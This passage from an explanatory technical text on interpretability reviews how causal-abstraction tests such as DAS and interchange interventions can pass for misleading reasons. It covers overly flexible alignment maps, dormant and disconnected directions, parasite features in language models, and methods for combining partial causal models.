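- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are all plausible for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some models cannot produce every token in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

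The proof depends on hidden states that no ordinary run produces. Ordinary runs reach only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each state they reach its own number on every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole run, so a variable's coordinate determines the variable's value along with everything else about the run.

If we swap nothing, the inverse map restores the original hidden state and the network answers as usual. After a swap, the coordinates come from different runs. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the untouched ones identify the base, so together they determine the high-level model's answer. The inverse map is still undefined for these mixtures, so we can send each one to a hidden state from which the later layers produce that answer. The third condition guarantees that such states exist,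 and there are always enough unused ones to keep the map one-to-one. Repeating this layer by layer completes the proof.

In this construction, the alignment map itself identifies the base and source inputs, computes the high-level model's answer, and puts the network into a state that produces that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

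### Random language models with perfect scores

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network. They applied this version to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. Their high-level model uses one variable to record whether the first or second name in the sentence is repeated, then outputs the other name.

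With the non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100% or very close to it, although such models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because its last condition requires the network to solve the task. That condition is necessary because the map cannot change the network's output when nothing is swapped. However, IIA is measured on runs with a swap, and a swap between two different sentences gives the map a mixture that it can send to either answer.

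The results during training were similar. Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including earlier ones. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance.

In these experiments the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably high. The perfect scores for random models therefore seem to depend on training the map on the same names used in the test.

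Learned maps also fell short of the theorem when Sutter and colleagues tried a high-level model of the task with two pairs of objects that only copies the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. IIA stayed near 50% for every type of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. They conclude that their map was probably too small to represent the function in the proof.

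### How a map can absorb an interaction

If an alignment map can carry out part of the computation, it can also compute an interaction, which then disappears from the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with two causal models that solve the task with two pairs. In the usual model, $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each pair matches, and the output is 1 if they agree. The second model keeps $B_1$ but replaces $B_2$ with $D$, which is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree, and its output copies $D$.

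The change of variables is invertible because $B_1$ and $D$ together determine $B_2$. But in the first model the effect of $B_1$ on the output depends entirely on $B_2$, while in the second $B_1$ has no effect on the output.

Suppose a network works like the first model and we explain it with the second. Both pairs match on the base input. We then replace $B_1$ with 0.

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $D$ | Output |
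|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B_1$ replaced, $B_2$ kept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $B_1$ replaced, $D$ kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the test in the new coordinates. It passes because the second model and the network both output 1. But keeping $D$ at 1 forces the inverse map to change $B_2$ as well, which cancels the effect of changing $B_1$. The interaction also remains in the second model, because the rule for $D$ still has to compare the two pairs. It is gone only from the step between the hidden layer and the output, where the network computes it.

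The two descriptions are exact re-expressions of each other, so neither is wrong. Whether two variables interact therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the network. The number of possible coordinates grows quickly with the number of variables. Two binary variables have four joint states and 24 invertible re-expressions. Only 8 of these keep the variables separate, by reordering them or exchanging 0 and 1. Three binary variables have 40,320 re-expressions, of which 48 keep them separate.

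No linear map can turn $B_1$ and $B_2$ into $D$, because agreement between two bits is not a linear function of them. Linear maps should therefore preserve this kind of interaction, while non-linear ones may not. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues is relevant to that prediction. The task is to decide whether (P and Q) or (Q and R) holds, where P, Q and R are each true when the two vectors in a given pair are equal. Two algorithms for this task always give the same answer. The first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and joins them with OR, and the second computes "Q" and "P or R" and joins them with AND. Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, and measured the IIA of both algorithms on each network.

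| Network trained to finish with | Alignment map | IIA, algorithm ending in OR | IIA, algorithm ending in AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| OR | Non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| AND | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| AND | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both networks, but the non-linear map does not distinguish between the algorithms. OR and AND are interactions of opposite sign, so IIA with a flexible map gives no information about the sign of the interaction the network uses. These networks had only 24 neurons per hidden layer, and the scores are the best of ten runs, but the absorption did occur in a case where the experimenters knew the right algorithm.

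### More than one explanation can fit

Other work also suggests that a good score does not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.
- One circuit can have several interpretations.
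- Several algorithms can be causally aligned with the same network.
- One algorithm can be aligned with different subspaces of the network.

The first two concern circuits and what they compute, so restricting the alignment map would not remove them. The earlier OR network with two identical neurons is a small example of the first. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate, so the ambiguity in their networks does not come from an incomplete search. It is hard to infer from this whether larger networks are more or less ambiguous, because they have room for more alternatives but researchers can also test them on more varied inputs.

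Some of these alternatives are harmless. If two algorithms re-express each other, as $B_2$ and $D$ do, they give the same result for every intervention once we translate it correctly. The choice between them matters when someone wants to edit a particular component or predict what happens when it fails, because the two descriptions differ in what else has to change.

### Is linearity a good restriction?

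Requiring the map to be linear blocks the construction in the proof, and in the experiments above it distinguished trained networks from random ones and one algorithm from the other. But it is not a complete safeguard. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks and found that IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that some have the desired effect. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the network's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. A learned linear subspace can also change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

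Conversely, linear maps may miss information that networks store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies suggesting this. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, non-linear probes recover syntactic structure better than linear ones, and some recurrent networks store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear form.

Some of these findings count more against DAS than others. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate that plane, and DAS can then swap both coordinates together. It would fail here only if the experimenter gave the variable only one coordinate. The recurrent networks are a more serious problem, because a variable stored as they store it may have no linear subspace of its own. A low IIA with a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a variable.

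Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the IOI task because the linear map's score followed the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who train probes to read information off activations had the same dispute about how powerful a probe may be and never settled it.

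### Is generalisation a better one?

One can require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it, instead of limiting its form. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect neural networks to the problem of empty mappings, which is older than they are. Philosophers once proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes its changes of state mirror those of the computation. Many of them came to think this was too permissive because of a series of "triviality arguments". David Chalmers responded that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those in the computation.

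Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make that requirement precise. They accept that this leaves open which mappings to admit, and that lax rules lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They think the most useful way to approach these issues is through generalisation and prediction. A mapping that only stores the right answers does badly by this standard, because it gives no predictions for cases it has not stored.

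The experiment with separate names supports them, since the random model no longer scored perfectly. But the experiment with AND and OR shows the limit of this reply, because the wrong algorithm still passed when Sutter and colleagues scored those maps on new inputs. A map that converts one algorithm's variables into the other's can learn a short logical rule that holds for new inputs as well as old ones, so it does not need to memorise anything. Testing on new inputs therefore rules out maps that memorise, but not maps that compute such a rule.

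An experimenter who needs a non-linear map can still run controls, such as fitting the same type of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network or to a rival high-level model that combines its variables differently. If either control scores as high as the proposed explanation, the score is weak evidence about the trained network. It also helps, particularly for an interaction, to check the values the map writes into the original neurons. In the example with $B_1$ and $D$, reading $B_2$ after the swap would show that it had changed from 1 to 0, although under the explanation the intervention changes only $B_1$.

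## Can an interchange test succeed through a pathway the network does not use?

Yes, swapping part of a hidden state can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that carries no signal in ordinary runs, even when the alignment map is linear.

### How two unrelated directions can look like one variable

To pass an interchange test, a direction in activation space must have different values on the base and source inputs, because otherwise the swap changes nothing. Changing its value must also affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from two different directions. One is a disconnected direction, whose value separates the inputs but has no effect on any later part of the network. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value on every input.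 A direction halfway between them has both properties.

Their example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The number reaches the output through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We now swap only the value along the mixed direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

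$$h^* = h(b) + \big(v \cdot h(s) - v \cdot h(b)\big)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The swap uses the difference between the inputs in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, and leaves $h_3$ at 1. The output is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what it would be if the mixed direction held the input.

This works for every base and source, so the high-level model with $V = x$ and output $V$ is an exact abstraction whether we match $V$ with $h_3$ or with the mixed direction. Further swaps show that the two directions play different roles. If we swap $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely, the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, although the mixed direction lies within those two units. If we swap the mixed direction and $h_3$ together, the output is 9 instead of 5.

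### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the later name-mover heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second. MLP layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among this layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name.

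| What the experimenters swapped | Average reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
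| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The layer's 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the network only through 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity are disconnected. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the network, so for that row Makelov and colleagues defined the connected part as whatever affects where the three name movers attend.

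The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect without its own disconnected part. But swapping this direction alone changes more answers than swapping the whole residual stream, so it also has some effect that a complete swap does not.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They expect similar directions in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through.

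### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in disconnected dimensions too, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

To show this, they apply the check from the table to $h_3$ in the copying network, which both sides agree is the carrier. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same inputs of 1 and 5, swapping along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject $h_3$.

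The result depends on the length of the connected part, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to 1. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the base state and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues, however, say rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The mixed direction also passes with rescaling, but gives 2.6 without it. The check therefore rejects both directions or accepts both, because the network has a single output and any connected part points the same way. The example is weak evidence of how the check performs on a layer with 768 outputs.

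Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and got about the same figure when they repeated the experiment. They add that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference on the IOI task is about 3.5, so a reduction of almost half is substantial.

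Their results also show why a low IIA for one component is weak evidence that it carries no information. Every attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when they tested it alone, including L8H6, which had the largest noising effect of all 144 heads in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Heads 6 and 10 together scored below 20%, while the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%. IIA counts only changed answers, and changing an answer may require several heads.

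Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL to change one fact into another, such as making "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. The corresponding high-level model only returns the source's answer, so a successful swap would be unsurprising.

The remaining disagreement is about which description of the network to prefer. If we rotate the copying network's hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes an axis, the output is $x - x + x$. The mixed direction contributes the first $x$, another axis contributes the $-x$ that cancels it, and $h_3$ contributes the last $x$. In these coordinates, the mixed direction carries the input, and the swap changes its value without changing the axis that normally cancels it. Wu and colleagues accept this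 as a second valid abstraction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the true explanation is hard to define, but they think such exact cancellation is probably uncommon.

The definition of causal abstraction cannot settle this, because it concerns outputs after interventions and both descriptions predict those correctly. Makelov and colleagues have the better case on what the MLP layer ordinarily does, because swapping the whole layer doesn't shift the output toward the wrong answer and the layer's trained weights aren't needed to produce the effect.

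### Hidden states that no input produces

In the copying network, every ordinary hidden state has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so the state (3, 2, 1) occurs only after an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent representations and argues that they are common.

Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside almost any natural region, except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

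They also compared natural hidden states with states altered by three methods: shifting activations by the mean difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. For each method, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make an explanation wrong.

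A divergence $u$ is harmless to a layer's computation if the layer's weight matrix $W$ maps it to zero, because then $W(h + u) = Wh$ for any activation $h$. More generally, a divergence is harmless to a claim about the network's behaviour if the later layers give the same output with or without it, but it may still undermine a claim about what happens within those layers.

The copying network illustrates this dependence on the claim. Swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural. It differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the disconnected unit, so the divergence does not affect the claim that $h_3$ carries the number. The state (3, 2, 1) also gives the output 5, so it is harmless if the claim is only about the output, but misleading if the claim is that the network carries the number along the mixed direction.

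Grant and colleagues describe two harmful cases. In the first, an unnatural state activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted output, so a wrong explanation passes the test. In the second, an unnatural state changes how the network would behave in situations the test does not cover, so the experimenter sees only the expected output. Hidden pathways can also involve interactions between components, as the extra term does in the network constructed earlier.

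As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment with an additional penalty, the Counterfactual Latent loss, that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced divergence without making interventions less accurate. A modified version, which penalises divergence only along the directions matched with variables, improved interventions on synthetic tasks when inputs were unlike the training data. The researchers present the method as a first step because it reduces divergence in general without identifying which divergences are harmful. The method also cannot rule out a misleading swap that produces a natural state.

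### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows how such a swap can occur. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that don't. A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when its value crosses a threshold. A parasite feature results when an alignment map joins a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the network doesn't use together. Unlike in the case Makelov and colleagues describe, the discriminative direction can be connected to the output, and the steering direction can be active in ordinary runs.

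One thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. We make a copy and add one neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Yet an alignment map can combine this neuron and the direction that controls the verb into one feature. Swapping that feature then makes the network appear to choose the verb by the subject's gender, with "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter".

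To see how this works, write the hidden state as (gender, number), with number −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and suppose the model chooses "are" when number is above 0.5. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). When an invertible linear map supplies the coordinates, swapping one of them has the form

$$h^* = h(b) + \big(r \cdot (h(s) - h(b))\big)\,w$$

The swap measures the state along $r$ and changes it along $w$. The two directions can differ, provided that $r \cdot w = 1$. We can choose $r = (1, 0)$, which measures gender, and $w = (1, 1)$, which changes gender and number together. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the state becomes (−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model chooses "are". "The women" would produce the same state, so checking for unnatural states would not reveal the problem.

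A rotation has to use the same direction for $r$ and $w$. If that direction is halfway between gender and number, the swap changes number by only 1 and the state becomes (0, 0), which is not enough to produce "are".

### What the theorem requires

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join a feature to an effect under three assumptions:

- A steering direction for the effect exists.
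- A discriminative direction for the feature exists.
- The two directions are not parallel, and the hidden states are sufficiently well separated. Swaps between inputs that differ in the feature must be able to cross the steering threshold, while swaps between inputs that agree on it must not.

The separation condition is

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

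The gap is the smallest distance between a natural state and the steering threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs of the same class, and max is the largest absolute natural value along the steering direction. Every input lies more than $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ from zero along the discriminative direction. In the example, if gender values lie between 0.95 and 1.05 in absolute value, the left side is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the right side is about 0.8.

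The proof also relies on an unlisted condition, that the network's ordinary answers already agree with the proposed algorithm. A swap between two inputs of the same class should leave the output unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. The gender rule fails this condition because the unaltered model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". An ordinary accuracy test would therefore expose that rule, but it cannot detect when the network solves the task by a different method from the proposed algorithm.

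A separate theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify a small difference. It requires $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ to be larger than max plus $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and limits the variation within each class along both directions. In the example, gender values of ±1 are too small, but ±3 would suffice. The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which would push the output the wrong way, but adding them gives the stated result.

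### Steering by a rule the model does not follow

Sutter and colleagues used a map in their experiments that is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, applies an invertible linear map to just two coordinates, and swaps one of them.

In Pythia-1B, they trained this map on the gender rule with 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. The swap strongly shifted the model towards the verb form the rule requires, with the largest effect in layer 4. A rotation alone had a smaller effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the map to rotations did not reduce the effect there.

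They found another implausible rule in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that described something as, for instance, impressive and rewarding. The learned map made the model's judgement of sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and it multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37.

The same thing can happen with a sensible rule that someone might propose as an explanation. A person adding two-digit numbers carries a one when the last digits sum to more than 9. Llama-3.1-8B might do the same with an internal carry variable. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we replace the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second, the model should answer 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find a direction that worked this way. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with the more flexible map and got their best results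 in layer 20.

They then trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the intervention worked in at least 96.6% of cases. In ordinary addition, a carry never changes the answer by 7. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable, since the method would probably have succeeded whether or not the network used one.

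These results make the problem more serious than the earlier theorem about unrestricted maps did, because a linear map can create an apparent mechanism just by joining two directions that do not normally work together. It cannot create the directions themselves, so a high score still suggests that the information is available at that layer and that intervening there can control the output, but it does not establish that the network connects the two directions.

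### A geometric diagnostic

Sutter and colleagues looked for this missing connection by testing points in the two-dimensional space that the map had learned. For each point, they set a random prompt's two coordinates to that point and recorded how the output changed.

In a simplified picture of the carry case, sums with a carry lie near (1, −1) and sums without one lie near (−1, 1). Swapping only the first coordinate moves a prompt to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the answer rises or falls by 10. But swapping both coordinates moves the prompt from one group to the other, through a region where the answer does not change. The direction that separates the groups is perpendicular to the direction that controls the answer. The gender rule has the same pattern.

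The control used the same kind of map, trained on the real rule that a verb agrees with its subject in number. Singular and plural prompts lie inside the regions that produce the matching verb forms, so moving from one group to the other changes the verb. The direction that separates the inputs can therefore also control the output.

The right angle is less informative than the effect of moving between groups, because a linear map can change angles by stretching the space. Swapping both coordinates resembles swapping the whole MLP layer in the IOI experiment, where the effect of the learned direction disappeared. However, the control comes from a different task, and there is no example of a real carry variable for comparison. Sutter and colleagues also define independence between directions only informally. Whether a sum has a carry is relevant to its tens digit, so the case against this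 feature depends on how the model processes the two directions rather than on their meanings.

### Why removing the subspace is not conclusive

Sutter and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's hidden state in layer 20, and accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, average accuracy was 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. If the last digits are uniformly distributed, 45% of sums involve a carry, so removing the only record of the carry should cause far more errors.

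But even if the network uses the subspace, self-repair by later components or a second copy of the carry could keep the accuracy high when the subspace is removed. We would therefore expect the small drop in accuracy whether the subspace is unused or is used but has a good backup. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Holding the suspected backups at their ordinary values during the removal would help to distinguish these two cases.

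The diagnostic is better evidence against this particular feature because it shows that changing the supposed carry value has no effect unless the swap also moves the prompt along the steering direction. Neither test rules out a carry variable in Llama, since the model could store one in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot isolate.

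## What can be done when a causal model is only partly faithful?

The five main options are to enlarge the group of components that represents a variable, add the missing interaction to the high-level model, limit the claim to some inputs, combine several models, or train the network to fit the causal model. Each can raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but sometimes only because the new claim is easier to satisfy. It therefore helps to check how well a component with no effect scores on the same tests.

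### Enlarging the group or changing the rule

The first two options suit different failures. Grouping repaired the alignment of the earlier OR network, but the network with the extra term $c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2)$ needed a new rule for the output.

Enlarging a group too far can make the tests uninformative. If the group contains a layer's whole state at every token position, swapping in its values from a source input makes the network give the source's answer. A high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer then passes every test, at any layer of any network that solves the task. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this the trivial model because it is perfectly faithful but leaves the network a black box.

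### Combining models

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, and asked in what order the network adds them. Each candidate model has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three (the trivial model). For each candidate and layer, they used DAS to look for a 256-dimensional subspace that matches the variable.

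The models with a single number had high IIA up to layer 4, but only the trivial model had high IIA at layer 11. Between those layers, all the other candidates were partly right. $X + Y$ did better than the other two partial sums, probably because the network can attend to $X$ when it processes $Y$ but cannot attend to $Z$, which comes later.

A combined model assigns different inputs to different candidates. On each input, the variables of the assigned candidate are active and all others have a null value. The procedure for dividing the inputs is as follows:

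1. For each candidate, swap its variable between every two inputs, in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both results match the candidate's prediction, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. These scores form a graph with inputs as nodes, and the 1,000 possible sums give 499,500 pairs.
2. Choose a faithfulness threshold $\lambda$. For each candidate, start with the inputs that match the most others and add inputs to a group as long as the average score within the group is at least $\lambda$.
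3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Give any inputs left over to the trivial model.

The strength of the resulting hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, five inputs are assigned to one candidate, with an average score of 0.45. None of the remaining three can be assigned to the other candidate, so they go to the trivial model and the strength is 5/8. The search is greedy, so it may miss a larger group.

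Raising the threshold makes the hypothesis more faithful but usually weaker. In layer 7, combined models covered more sums than single candidates at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but this advantage disappeared at 0.8.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". Each expression has an optional "not" in three places, either "and" or "or" in the middle, and a truth value for each of $X$ and $Y$, which makes 64 inputs. The table gives the strength in layer 10 at a threshold of 100%.

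| Candidates | Share of inputs explained |
|---|---|
| Any one of the candidates below | 50% or less |
| $X$, combined with $X$ after its own "not" | 75% |
| The "not" before $X$, combined with $X$ after both the inner and outer "not" | 88% |

### What a component with no effect would explain

The first two results are no better than those of components that do nothing. Swapping such a component never changes the network's output, so it passes whenever the high-level model also predicts no change. Swapping $X$ among the 32 inputs on which it is true changes nothing in the high-level model, so a component with no effect explains half of all inputs perfectly. A second such component, standing for $X$ after its own "not", explains half of the remaining 32 inputs, which brings the total to 75%.

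Two components with no effect could reach at most 75% for the last pair of candidates too, so the 88% is evidence that at least one of the subspaces has the effect specified in the causal model. Each candidate alone explained all 64 inputs at a threshold of 0.8, but this threshold is a weak test because a component with no effect would score about 75% over all pairs for any of these variables.

The addition task is more demanding because any change in the swapped variable changes the sum. A component with no effect would perfectly explain only 10% of the inputs, and two such components would explain at most 20%. Strength should therefore be compared with this baseline, which depends on the task and the variable.

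### When base and source belong to different groups

The scores for a combined model come only from pairs of inputs within the same group. If two groups contain half and a quarter of the inputs, about 31% of all ordered pairs count towards the score.

The high-level model makes no clear prediction for some of the other pairs. Suppose the base belongs to a group in which the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first, and the source to a group in which it adds $Y$ and $Z$ first. The variable $X + Y$ is null on the source, and the base's rule cannot add a null value to $Z$. The matching subspace in the network still holds some activation, so the network gives an answer that the high-level model does not predict.

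Swapping $Y + Z$ instead does give a prediction. The output should stay the same, because that variable is inactive on the base. Pîslar and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it could easily fail, because they learned each subspace separately and two of them could overlap.

The greedy procedure also returns a list of inputs without identifying what distinguishes the groups. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use failures between groups to identify the difference. They trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \text{ AND } o_2) \text{ OR } o_3$ and deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a direction in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%.

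They then looked for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs passed in both directions. They found two, one in which "$o_1$ AND $o_2$" was false and one in which it was true. IIA was high within each group and low between them.

In the first group the answer is $o_3$, so a direction that carries only $o_3$ can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. If the three variables are independent and each is true half the time, such a direction would have an IIA of about 81% overall, close to the observed figure. In the second group the answer is always true, so swaps within it would pass whatever the direction carried. The failed swaps between the groups are more informative because they reveal the missing variable, "$o_1$ AND $o_2$". Li and colleagues added this variable, repeated the procedure on it and found $o_1$ as a separate part of it. A single model that includes the interaction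 can then replace the two groups.

Muratore and Mathis object that researchers have to propose an algorithm before they have studied the network. This is less of a problem if the failures of a crude first proposal suggest a better one. But Li and colleagues mostly tested models with one variable, and they warn that large groups with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may be hard to find when several variables interact.

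High IIA within a group of inputs can also be misleading. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer unchanged, so a component with no effect would also score well. They rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

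### Several mechanisms on the same input

Dividing the inputs does not work if a network uses several mechanisms at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and what they love. Earlier work on short lists suggested that models find the position of the relevant pair and retrieve the answer from that position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional mechanism with a lexical mechanism, which looks for the item bound to the name in the question, and a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer directly to the answer.

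The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer of this kind cannot pass information from later positions to earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot reach the position of "Tim", so the model needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim" to answer "Who loves tea?"

To separate the mechanisms, they designed inputs for which each predicts a different answer:

- Base: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
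- Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token of the base with the one from the source, just before the model retrieves the answer. The question in the source is about the second pair, so the positional mechanism predicts "jam". The lexical mechanism finds the item paired with Ann in the base and predicts "ale", and the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", the source's answer.

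A swap that copied the source's answer would also produce "pie", so the control used a source whose answer did not appear in the base. Swapping at the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, but swapping one layer later did. This suggests that the earlier layer holds a pointer and the later one holds the answer itself.

In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby positions. The pattern held across nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

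The combined model adds up a contribution from each mechanism. If the three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in the list, the score of the entity in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve with a position-dependent width, centred on $i_P$. The other two terms each favour a single group. All three variables have a value on every input, so the problem of null values does not arise.

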